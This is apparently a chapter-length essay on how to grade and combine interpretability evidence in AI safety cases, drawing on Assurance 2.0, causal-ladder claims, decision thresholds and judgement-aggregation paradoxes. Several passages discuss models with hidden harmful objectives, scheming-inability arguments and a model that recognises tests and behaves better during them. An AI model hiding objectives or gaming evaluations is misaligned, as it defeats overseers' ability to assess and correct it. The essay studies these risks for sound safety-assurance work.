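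Chance can also affect which circuit researchers find. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, cites a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues treated finding a circuit as a statistical estimation problem. Scores from single inputs varied so much that modest changes to the inputs or settings could produce a different circuit.

Some high scores have nothing to do with what a model learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis picked out "active" regions because they had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues looked for the same kind of mistake in research on language models.

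Researchers trained probes to detect whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. They then scrambled BERT's weights at random 100 times and trained probes on each scrambled copy. They could not statistically distinguish the real model from the scrambled ones at any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend. When they probed for parts of speech instead, only the middle layers beat the scrambled copies.

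BERT's other layers may still contain the information. Much of what a part-of-speech probe needs is in the words themselves, and random layers preserve it. The fair measure of what the model has computed is therefore how much better probes do on it than on randomised copies. That advantage can be real. In Pythia-160m, a small model, probes for the latitude and longitude of named places clearly beat those on randomised copies by the final layers. Compared with guessing, though, even the raw word representations looked like an impressive map of the world.

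Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues turn the comparison into a test. If *T* is the score on the real model and *B* is the number of randomised models, then

*p* = (1 + number of randomised models scoring at least *T*) / (*B* + 1)

An explanation that beats each of 20 randomised models gets *p* = 1/21, or just under 0.05. The auditors could run this comparison for their 80% figure. If the same method "explained" 75% of a network with random weights, the overseer should give the 80% much less weight. The comparison can require little compute, since several kinds of randomisation need no retraining and at most one extra run of the model.

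Beating random networks is still a low standard, and it doesn't distinguish between rival explanations that perform equally well. In the paper's small example, a network copies an input *X*, either 0 or 1, into two places, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only *A*, one with only *B* and one with both all reproduce the output perfectly. To separate them, a researcher can set *A* to 1 while *X* is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only *A*. Until somebody runs these tests, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues would have researchers report all three circuits instead of choosing one. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between rival circuits.

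In general, they recommend that an explanation come with a range of uncertainty, as the result of a clinical trial does. This kind of grading is more demanding than reporting only a percentage, and it would have made the 87% look much less reliable in 2022.

### Three proposed scales

A single score is also limited because good results on one kind of test may not carry over to another. Quirke studied attention heads that seemed to handle arithmetic with clock times in Qwen, an openly available model. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of prompt. Probes could read task information from the heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

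By most standards this evidence would earn a high grade. Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. If the head carried the instruction to add, the model should have begun adding. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt. The head was carrying broad information about the context. Quirke ran the full version of this test on only about half of the planned combinations of model and task, without complete error bars, but one counterexample is enough to show that a head can be necessary, readable and repairable without carrying the computation that researchers attribute to it.

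Three proposals try to record strength in a form that an outsider could use.

A 2026 proposal would replace the single score with an evidence profile, a short record for each internal representation that researchers have labelled. The profile records how reliably the representation detects the behaviour (signal quality), whether changing the representation changes the behaviour (causal validation), and whether the label fits better than its rivals (specificity). The assessor then writes down the strongest claim that these entries justify.

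Specificity is the most useful addition. Suppose researchers find a direction that seems to represent planning a cyberattack. It has an AUROC of 0.96 and passes tests of necessity and sufficiency. If it also activates when someone is optimising a compiler, it may represent long technical reasoning in general. In that case, the earlier measurements would still be correct, but the label would be wrong, and a monitor that used the direction to detect cyberattacks would flag innocent programmers. The profile would show specificity as "partial" until someone had tested the competing labels. However, there is no standard test for specificity, and two assessors could disagree about the strongest claim that the same record justifies.

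Lan and colleagues sketch a system that would grade a circuit from A to E on how close it is to minimal. It uses probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Some inputs are measurements, such as how far performance drops when researchers remove a particular connection. From these, the system infers quantities that nobody measures directly, such as how critical each connection is and how nearly minimal the whole circuit is. Thresholds at 0.95, 0.90 and so on down to 0.60 help convert the minimality score into a letter.

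Grades are attractive because they can change. Lan and colleagues want a claim's rating to fall automatically when an assumption beneath it turns out to be false, and everyone who follows the claim to be alerted. They treat the scores as suggestions for people to check. But letter grades have several cut-offs instead of one, and circuits scoring 0.949 and 0.951 get different grades. Minimality is also the wrong quality to grade for the auditors' purposes, because a few superfluous parts in an explanation would do the overseer no harm, whereas a missing part could be the harmful objective. Lan and colleagues offer minimality as one example of a method that others could adapt, so someone could build a similar grade for completeness.

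**Rungs of the causal ladder.** Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), use no score at all. They sort evidence by the kind of causal question it can answer, following a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and match the wording of a claim to the evidence. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

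- **Association:** activations at some layer predict refusal. Researchers may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model computes refusal there.
- **Intervention:** changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. Researchers may say so for the conditions they tested. They may not call it *the* refusal mechanism or assume that it will work against new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.
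- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt where the model gave in, a specific change would have made it refuse. Researchers may say this about that prompt only.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues found that 53.5% were worded in a way that a reader could take to mean more than the method supports. In a typical case, researchers altered some activations and then wrote that a component "encodes" a concept. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text. The figure fell to 47% when the team gave authors the benefit of the doubt on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did the initial coding under human oversight, with only moderate agreement among them. The team presents the result as a finding about vocabulary and doesn't want its checklist used to score past work.

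The auditors' 80% shows how differently the three scales treat the same explanation:

| Scale | What the auditors would record | What the overseer would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence profile | Separate entries for detection, causal effect and specificity, and the strongest claim they justify | An agreed way to test specificity |
| Letter grade (Lan and colleagues) | A letter for minimality, once someone had measured what each part contributes | Any rating of what the explanation leaves out |
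| Causal ladder (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues) | "Intervention": on the prompts studied, the identified parts preserve most of the behaviour | A way to compare two explanations on the same rung |

The ladder would probably do most to improve a safety case today, because it prevents people from inferring "the model has no hidden harmful objective" from "these parts preserve most of the behaviour we studied", and nobody has to invent a number to use it. But it can't distinguish a 61% explanation from a 95% one, and making that distinction was the reason for wanting grades. An overseer would need both the ladder, to limit the claim, and a measured score with its comparisons, to show how well the evidence supports it.

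### The objection of false precision

The safety researchers Graydon and Holloway distrust numerical confidence in safety cases because numbers can look more exact than the knowledge behind them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take this worry seriously in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* and compare two disasters.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had serious concerns about how the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, would perform in the cold, but they expressed these concerns in words rather than numbers. Management relied instead on quantitative risk estimates that were wrong and made too little allowance for what nobody knew.

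In 1961 the United States backed an invasion of Cuba by exiles at the Bay of Pigs, after an assessment that gave the plan a "fair chance". People read the phrase differently, and this contributed to a major strategic failure, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, who take the example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A percentage might also have been badly wrong, but everyone would at least have been arguing about the same estimate.

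Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that numbers can suppress judgement when people use them carelessly but can sharpen it when people use them well. They find numbers most useful where different parts of a system pose different risks. Aircraft software, for instance, has five assurance levels, from A to E. Engineers who want to save money by relaxing the evidence for a low-risk item need to estimate how much confidence they are giving up. An estimate can also reveal that confidence is spread unevenly across an argument, with great effort going into one branch and very little into another.

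They also say that confidence in a claim is a subjective judgement, however carefully a group arrives at it. Interpretability makes this easy to miss, because a safety case may print "80% faithfulness" near "80% confidence". The faithfulness score comes from a repeatable experiment, while the confidence figure is somebody's opinion. An overseer who confuses them repeats management's mistake with Challenger, since a precise measurement of the explained part of a model doesn't estimate the danger in the rest.

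Replacing 87% with "strong" helps only a little. It would still have misled people about the IOI circuit, and it also risks the "fair chance" problem. A category is safer when its definition names the tests behind it. "Moderate", for example, could mean that an explanation beats randomised networks under every ablation method tried but falls below 80% faithfulness on at least one of them. The IOI circuit could then be rated no higher than moderate, and anyone who disagreed would know which experiment to repeat.

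## The case for checking the argument first and grading afterwards

A definition like that already combines pass-fail verdicts with grades, since an explanation must pass named tests before anyone may call it "moderate". Assurance 2.0 does the same for the whole safety case. Its assessors decide whether the argument works, then try to break it, and only then estimate how much doubt remains.

### The layers of Assurance 2.0

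Assessors check the argument's logic first. An argument is valid if every claim connects to a single top-level claim and every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. Software can check this without interpreting the claims. An argument is sound if its premises are also true, which people have to judge. For each step, they read the written justification and decide whether the smaller claims, together with the side-claim, guarantee the larger one.

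Bloomfield and Rushby object to steps whose subclaims merely "strongly suggest" the conclusion, because something must be missing and nobody knows what. In their 2022 paper, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, they advise a writer who can't find the missing condition to add a claim labelled "something missing here", so that readers can at least see the gap. The auditors would need such a label if they went straight from "none of the identified parts serves a harmful objective" to "the model has no hidden harmful objective".

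Checking the logic first can stop people from grading the wrong thing. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Damaged planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Someone who graded only the quality of these counts might have armoured the fuselage. But every plane in the sample had survived, so the holes were in places where a plane could be hit and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. Auditors who study a model only on prompts where it behaves well also have a sample that leaves out the failures.

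Next, assessors look for defeaters, which are objections that suspend a claim until someone answers them. If a defeater holds up, the developers must change the argument or the system, unless they can show that the flaw is insignificant. If someone refutes it, it can stay on record so that later reviewers don't have to raise it again. When a subclaim is false, the claim above it becomes unsupported, but not necessarily false. For example, if the auditors had mislabelled their features, they would lose their case that the model is harmless, but they wouldn't have shown that it is harmful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* goes beyond listing objections and develops the three most promising alternative conclusions from a brainstorm into structured counter-arguments.

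Some doubts will remain, but assessors may leave one unresolved only if the risk of wrongly dismissing it, given the worst that could follow, is below a threshold. They also have to consider how many doubts remain in total. Bloomfield and Rushby think it could be acceptable for an automated code checker to leave ten warnings for people to review, but not a hundred. The same could apply to uncertain labels on a model's features.

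Finally, assessors estimate the probability that each claim is true, working upwards from the evidence to the top-level claim.

### Why the numbers come last

Graydon and Holloway, safety researchers who distrust numerical confidence, examined 12 published methods for calculating it and altered the methods' examples. In one example, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have eliminated every hazard on a list, so the argument depends on the list being complete. Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%. The calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

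Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that such methods go wrong because they use a single calculation to establish both whether the argument works and how strong it is. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors would reject the altered example before calculating anything, because its list is almost certainly incomplete. Auditors who check whether each identified part of a model serves a harmful purpose also rely on a list, and 80% faithfulness is a sign that their list is incomplete.

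However, an argument is either sound or not. If engineers test less thoroughly and lower the required standard to match, the argument can stay sound even though it deserves less trust. Probabilities reflect this difference and can reveal weaknesses that a pass-fail verdict does not show.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which software passes its tests, and the argument for its correctness assumes that the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is right, is itself correct. Their model gives 99.5% confidence that software which passes is correct, but most of that confidence was there before the tests, because the model's inputs already implied a 98.5% chance. The model also gives faulty software a 33% chance of passing, which falls to 13% when the engineers also require a specification that is easy to test. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the inputs were "plucked from the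 air", but the exercise is still useful because it directs attention to the assumption about the oracle.

They therefore recommend probability as "an additional tool" and keep soundness and the search for defeaters as the main criteria. They put little weight on the absolute figures and use probabilities mainly to compare arguments or parts of one argument. Assessors may also recheck the logic when a figure surprises them.

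### A probability inside the claim, or confidence in the claim

A claim can itself contain a probability, such as "this shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 demands". The evidence then has to establish that figure. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an internal assessment, and some nuclear safety cases use it. In an external assessment, the claim contains no number ("the software is correct") and assessors state how strongly they believe it. For an explanation, the two might look like this:

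- **Internal:** on prompts typical of deployment, the identified parts fail to reproduce the model's answer less than once in 1,000 times.
- **External:** the model has no hidden harmful objective, and the auditors are 90% confident of this.

Suppose the auditors draw 3,000 prompts at random from real use and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result is reasonable support for the internal claim. No such test could produce the 90%, because there is only one model, and it either has a hidden harmful objective or doesn't.

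When a safety case includes a probability in its claim, someone still needs to assess how confident we should be in that claim. Barrett and colleagues tested their proposals about understanding on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wants Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work beside people. The top-level claim of its draft safety case was that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000. The team listed as an open defeater against its own claim that nobody had derived the figure or assessed how confident anyone should be in it.

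Confidence that a system has no dangerous fault can be converted into a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby do so with a simple formula. If *c* is that confidence and *f* is the probability that a faulty system fails on any one use, then

P(failure on one use) = (1 − *c*) × *f*

Early nuclear regulators in effect set *c* to zero and relied on enough testing to show that *f* was below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted 90% confidence from a good safety case, testing to 1 in 100 would have given the same result. The chance of getting through *n* uses without any failure is

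*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

which never falls below *c*, however large *n* becomes. If a faulty model fails once in 100,000 uses and people use it a million times, the second term almost vanishes. The chance that such a model eventually causes harm is then very nearly 1 − *c*.

Explanations could be valuable because testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing fewer than one failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing. Limited testing can support a much stronger claim when combined with a justified belief that there is no fault. But the method assumes that tests resemble use, and a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would break that assumption.

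### Turning confidence into a decision

An Assurance 2.0 review ends with a "sentencing statement", in which the assessor judges the system adequately safe, judges it unsafe, or finds the case insufficient to decide. The assessor also explains what evidence could have disproved the judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a human to make this judgement by drawing on every layer, and they offer no formula for it. An overseer who wants an explicit cut-off can derive one from how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do.

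Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe, *B* the benefit lost by holding back a safe model, and *L* the net loss from deploying an unsafe one. Compared with holding the model back, deployment gains *B* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*. It is worthwhile on average if

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* > 0

which rearranges to

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the loss to the benefit:

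| Loss from deploying an unsafe model | Deploy only if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 50% |
| 9 times the benefit | 10% |
| 99 times the benefit | 1% |
| 999 times the benefit | 0.1% |
| 9,999 times the benefit | 0.01% |

The same explanation can therefore be good enough for one release and inadequate for another. If the overseer's *p* after the audit is 3%, a small internal trial with *L* = 9*B* would be acceptable, but a public release with *L* = 99*B* would not. Conditions on the release also move the cut-off. Monitoring that halved *L* without reducing *B* would raise the public release's cut-off from 1% to about 2%. Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1% makes sense if the loss from a catastrophe would be 999 times the model's value.

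This rule is crude because it treats all unsafe models as equally harmful and leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. An overseer who particularly fears catastrophe would want a stricter cut-off than one based on average gains and losses.

The overseer must also allow for the safety argument being wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby take a formula for this from guidance by the International Atomic Energy Agency:

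*R* = *c* × *R*(argument right) + (1 − *c*) × *R*(argument wrong)

Here *R* is the risk and *c* is confidence in the argument. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong, and the overseer is 95% confident that it is right. The overall risk is then about 6 in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Reducing the 1 in 10,000 further would do little to lower the overall risk.

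### How aviation and industry set the level

Aviation's levels A to E come from the standard DO-178C, and A is the strictest. IEC 61508, the equivalent standard for industrial programmable electronics, has safety integrity levels from 4, the strictest, down to 1.

In aviation, Level A is considered suitable for a failure probability of one in a billion and Level D for one in a thousand, usually per hour of operation. Level A's cut-off is a million times lower, which would imply a loss roughly a million times greater if the benefit stayed the same.

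The levels also change what engineers must do. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. At Levels A to C, engineers must connect the code to detailed low-level requirements, and those to the high-level requirements. At Level D, they may connect the code directly to the high-level requirements, which takes less work but requires a larger step in reasoning.

American aviation guidance describes the one-in-a-billion figure as "an aid to engineering judgment", and nobody demonstrates it by measurement. The underlying requirement is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. Levels for AI explanations could work similarly. The lowest might require an explanation to beat randomised networks. The highest might also require auditors to rule out rival explanations and achieve a high detection rate on models with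 planted objectives.

### Whether the gate is just another cut-off

Assessors still have to decide when evidence is strong enough to treat a claim as true. This is difficult for the indirect object identification circuit, which would pass or fail depending on the test. Evidence that falls short may still be useful, however. Bloomfield and Rushby describe software tests that narrowly miss their coverage target. The engineers keep the results and reinforce them with static analysis, which examines the code without running it. A probe and a circuit could support each other in the same way if they were likely to fail for different reasons.

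It is also easy to skip the pass-fail check. In the argument for taking a model offline within seven days, Barrett and colleagues gave only 48% confidence to the claim that monitoring would detect every new type of cyberattack within a day. That means the claim was more likely false than true, so the argument should have failed before anyone calculated a total. Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless reuse the figure to demonstrate their own calculation. These were illustrations, not decisions about a release. A developer with an unfinished argument and a launch date would be even more tempted to calculate a total without checking the argument first.

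In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) would remove the temptation by not using probabilities. They classify each claim as true, false or uncertain. Evidence can establish a claim as true or false only if it points consistently one way, has an uncontroversial interpretation, and comes from trusted sources and sound methods. If a side-claim is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the rest of the evidence is.

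Hafver and colleagues give the example of software that looks for cracks in photographs. In their example, strong evidence shows that the software does as well as human experts who examine the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person. The claim that the software matches a physical inspection is therefore uncertain, and Hafver and colleagues would not accept any argument with such an unresolved doubt. They do allow an uncertain condition to be assumed by people who can enforce it, or who can detect when it fails and respond.

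The method has not been tried on real cases. Applied to the audit, it would return "uncertain" for an explanation that covered 80% of the behaviour and for one that covered 95%, unless someone had resolved the doubt about the remainder. That verdict fairly describes what the auditors know, but it gives the overseer no estimate of *p*. An overseer who followed the method strictly would hold back almost every current model. Assurance 2.0 is more practical because it lets assessors accept a doubt whose risk is small enough.

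### Simplifications that are true enough

A more basic objection is that no explanation of a large model could be part of a sound argument, because every explanation simplifies. A circuit tested with mean ablation, for instance, treats the rest of the network as if its activations never changed, which is false. If soundness requires true premises, a safety case that relies on one of these explanations seems to fail at the first layer.

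Barrett and colleagues take a reply from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's work on "felicitous falsehoods". These are deliberately inaccurate descriptions that improve understanding by bringing out structure that literal accuracy would hide. A metro map, for example, distorts distances so that passengers can see the connections. Unlike an ordinary assumption, which might turn out to be true, the map is known to be inaccurate.

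*Understanding* (2026) connects this idea to Assurance 2.0. A writer can state the simplification openly in the argument and justify it with a side-claim. For a circuit, the writer would need only claim that treating it as the model's whole mechanism makes no difference to this particular decision. That claim can be true of a very incomplete explanation, so partial explanations can, in principle, support sound arguments.

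Whether the unexplained part of a network can be ignored depends on the decision being made. Engineers who use a circuit to choose where to attach a monitor can ignore the rest of the network if the monitor works well without it. The auditors can't justify ignoring their unexplained 20% in the same way.

The only trial so far gives little encouragement. Over 12 weeks, a team of four built the RobotCorp case partly from DeepMind's scheming argument and looked for felicitous falsehoods in it. They found four candidates:

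- AI stealth is equivalent to human stealth.
- Oversight works as well on AI as it does on people.
- Situational awareness consists of exactly three components.
- A model without stealth and situational awareness cannot cause unacceptable harm.

None of the four candidates qualified as a felicitous falsehood. Three had too little evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth with a different argument. The team also changed the decision from whether to deploy the coding agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. The trial at least suggests that assessors won't excuse every weak assumption by calling it a felicitous falsehood. All four candidates concerned capabilities and oversight, so it is still unknown whether an explanation of a model's internals would do better.

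### Who decides what the stakes are

A developer receives much of the benefit from a release, while other people may bear most of the harm. Suppose *L* is 99*B*, but the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage. The developer would then use 9.9*B* and set a cut-off of about 9% rather than 1%, without misrepresenting any evidence.

The RobotCorp trial shows how widely a developer and a customer can differ on which harms a safety case should rule out. DeepMind's argument concerned "severe harm", which its outside reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion in damage. RobotCorp's threshold was $10 million, or any death, or more than one casualty, so DeepMind's argument could succeed without ruling out many of the harms that worried RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues conclude that many customers would find DeepMind's threshold far too high.

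RobotCorp's target also looks odd under the cost rule. For a loss of exactly $10 million, a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 makes sense only if three months' use of the coding agent is worth about $1,000. A robotics company would presumably expect to gain more than that. The target may reflect the possibility of deaths, or nobody may have compared it with the benefit. An overseer can do the same calculation for any safety case with a numerical threshold, and ask the developer to defend the ratio of benefit to loss that it implies.

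Aviation standards and regulations tie the required rigour to the severity of a failure. An AI regulator could similarly fix the ratio of *L* to *B*, or the cut-off itself, before seeing the evidence. Otherwise, a developer whose audit leaves a 3% chance that the model is unsafe can make that risk look acceptable by raising its estimate of the benefits.

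## What happens when many judgements are combined

When an overseer puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 3%, they reach that figure by combining many smaller judgements about tests, explanations and side-claims, not by measuring it. The way they combine these judgements can change the figure more than any one judgement does. Pass-fail verdicts and graded scores can both mislead at this stage.

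### Ten passes and a weak argument

Suppose a safety claim requires ten things to be true, and the auditors are 96% confident of each. Their pass mark is 95%, so all ten pass. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%

An overseer who saw only ten passes would not know that there was a one-in-three chance that at least one item was false. Rounding each 96% up to "true" hid a small chance of error, and these chances add up as the case grows. If ten claims like this one supported the top-level claim, the argument would depend on a hundred items, and the chance that all of them were true would be below 2%.

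The auditors could raise the pass mark. For ten items to reach 95% together, each would need about 99.5%, and for a hundred items, each would need about 99.95%. But the right mark depends on how many items the finished case contains, which auditors seldom know when they set the mark.

Rounding down also discards useful evidence. Suppose auditors are 94% confident in each of two explanations, either of which would be enough to support the safety claim. Both miss the 95% threshold, so a strict record contains no usable evidence. But if the explanations would fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%.

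In 1961 Kyburg turned the problem of rounding up into a paradox about lotteries. *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, by Douven and Romeijn, starts from this paradox. In a fair lottery with 25 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 96% chance of losing. Someone who accepts anything at least 95% likely must accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 25. Together, these claims imply that no ticket will win, which the person knows is false.

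Lottery tickets aren't independent, since each one that loses makes the others more likely to win. The chance that ten given tickets all lose is 15 in 25, or 60%, which is the lowest possible chance that ten items are all true when each is 96% likely. The highest is 96%, when all ten are true or false together. So even an overseer with the exact scores couldn't calculate this chance without knowing how the items were related.

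### When a panel votes

Verdicts can also clash when several people give them. Suppose an explanation supports the safety claim only if it is faithful and also covers the situations that the model will meet in deployment. Three auditors judge both points:

| | Is it faithful? | Does it cover deployment? | Does it support the safety claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | Yes | No | No |
| Auditor B | No | Yes | No |
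| Auditor C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel's judgements are inconsistent even though each auditor's are consistent. In separate votes, each two to one, the panel finds that the explanation meets each condition and that it fails to support the claim. A developer could truthfully report that the panel accepted both premises, while a critic could report, also truthfully, that it rejected the conclusion.

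A group can accept every premise of an argument by majority vote and still reject its conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts. Two of three judges might find that a contract was valid, and two that the defendant had breached it, while only one finds both and so holds the defendant liable. With three premises, the group can even reject the conclusion unanimously. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think the cost is bearable. But each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the purchase. A safety panel could likewise approve every step of an argument by majority vote when none of its members believes the conclusion.

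A cleverer way of counting votes won't fix this. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all of the following conditions and still guarantee the group a complete and logically consistent set of judgements:

- It accepts any combination of judgements from members who are each consistent.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

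In practice, groups drop one of the conditions or stop insisting on an answer to every question. The panel could vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, but it would then approve an explanation that two of its three members consider inadequate. If it voted only on the conclusion, the developer wouldn't learn what to fix, because a majority disagrees with each objection. It could also leave the decision to one person.

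The panel could instead require more than a simple majority. If there are *k* propositions and each needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, the accepted ones cannot contradict each other. Here *k* is 3, so all three auditors would have to agree, and the panel would not reach a verdict on any proposition. List and Pettit think few groups could function like that. A safety panel might be an exception, provided everyone understood that there would be no release without a verdict.

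The required majority rises with the number of propositions, just as the pass mark had to rise with the number of items. Douven and Romeijn explain that this happens because the two puzzles have the same structure. If every possible outcome of the lottery had a vote, a statement that was 96% likely would get 96% of the votes, so a pass mark on probability works like a required majority. Douven and Romeijn also show that adding exceptions, such as not accepting a well-supported statement if it clashes with others, doesn't help. A rule short of unanimity cannot guarantee consistency on every agenda if it uses only formal features, such as vote counts and logical relations, so somebody has to consider what the statements are about.

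Scores avoid the contradiction. If a yes counts as 100% and a no as 0%, the panel's average confidence is 67% for faithfulness, 67% for coverage and 33% for the conclusion. But if a safety case recorded only the averages for the two premises, multiplying them would give 44% for the conclusion. The separate averages don't show that A and B had different doubts, either of which is enough to reject the conclusion.

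### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Until recently Assurance 2.0 offered two ways to combine scores. The product rule multiplies the confidence *c* in each supporting claim:

confidence = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

This is correct when the conclusion needs every claim and the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule uses the doubt in each claim, *d* = 1 − *c*, and gives a minimum:

confidence ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ), or 0 if that is negative

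If ten claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 66% if they are independent, and at least 60% however they are related. These are the same figures as in the examples of the independent items and the lottery tickets.

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on their seven-day argument about taking a model offline. The argument has seven components: three items of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays. To be 95% confident of the seven-day limit, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component under either rule. Barrett and colleagues expected that level to be extremely difficult to reach for any component, and these seven are only a small part of the full case.

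With more modest illustrative values, such as 60% for the evidence about monitoring, the product rule gave 0.2 and the sum of doubts gave 0. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the second rule could no longer guarantee any confidence in the claim, though this doesn't mean that the claim is false.

Both rules also penalise thoroughness. Adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the total, so a developer who includes an awkward side-claim scores worse than one who leaves it out. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the figures by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

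Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules always gave very low confidence by the top of the argument, almost regardless of what the argument was. In logic, a claim stands only if everything it relies on is true, whatever the reason for having several supporting claims. Confidence, however, should depend heavily on that reason. A second, different test of the same property should raise confidence, while an extra step that could go wrong should lower it.

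### Four kinds of support

The replacement rules start from concerns, which are the possible ways for a claim to be false. Each supporting claim eliminates some concerns, and confidence is the share eliminated, counting likelier concerns more heavily. The combined figure therefore depends on how much the supporting claims overlap in what they rule out. Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example with three supporting claims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

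| Kind of support | Possible example | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse: each claim addresses the whole conclusion, and they fail independently | Three methods with different data and assumptions | 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ | 99.7% |
| Partitioned: each claim covers a separate part | Separate audits of chat, coding and agent use | Average, weighted by each part's share of the concern | 86.5%, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% |
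| Contained: one claim already covers what the others cover | One broad analysis and two narrower repeats | Highest single figure | 90% |
| Cumulative: each step depends on the steps before it | Detecting an attack, revising the safety case, shutting down the model | *c*₁ × (*c*₂ given step 1) × (*c*₃ given steps 1 and 2) | 76%, with 89% and 95% for the later steps |

The old rules give 61% and 55% for the same three claims. So the same scores can produce anything from 55% to 99.7%, and an overseer who doesn't know how the claims are related can't tell which figure to use.

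The seven-day argument is cumulative, because nobody can revise the safety case in response to an attack that monitoring has missed. Barrett and colleagues had already worded the later claims conditionally, for example as revision within five days of detection. Multiplying 48%, 81% and 56% is therefore correct, and it gives a confidence of about 22% even before the side-claim about delays is included. The new rules raise results that were too low because of the wrong formula, but a weak argument still gets a low result.

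Partitioned support is the natural way to think about an explanation that covers 80% of a model's behaviour. Suppose the auditors are 99% confident that the explained part is harmless but only 50% confident about the rest. Someone who used the shares of behaviour as weights would get

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 89%

But the rule calls for shares of the concern. If the auditors think that a hidden objective, should there be one, would most likely be in the part they can't explain, that part might deserve 90% of the weight:

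0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 50% ≈ 55%

Both calculations use the same faithfulness score, but only the second uses it properly, because its weights come from a separate judgement about where the danger is.

### Two methods with the same blind spot

The rule for diverse support is the most tempting one to apply to explanations because it raises confidence quickly. Suppose a probe and a sparse autoencoder both show no sign of a hidden objective, and the auditors are 90% confident in each result. Multiplying the two 10% doubts gives 1%, so their combined confidence is 99%.

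However, the auditors may have used activations from the same prompts for both methods. If the objective is active only on prompts they didn't try, both methods will miss it. Suppose 8 percentage points of each method's 10% doubt come from this shared gap and the rest is independent. The combined doubt is then just over 8%, so confidence is about 92%. Applying more methods to the same prompts would barely change this.

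Weak evidence leaves even more room for error. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two supporting claims, each with 49% confidence. If the claims are independent, the combined confidence is 74%. It falls to 49% if they rule out exactly the same concerns and rises to 98% if they rule out entirely different ones. Two mediocre explanations could therefore provide strong evidence together, or no more than one would alone.

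Bloomfield and Rushby want the safety case to state as a side-claim that the sources of evidence are independent, and they multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in that claim. In their example, software testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if the two methods are independent, but this falls to just under 90% if assessors are only 90% confident that they are.

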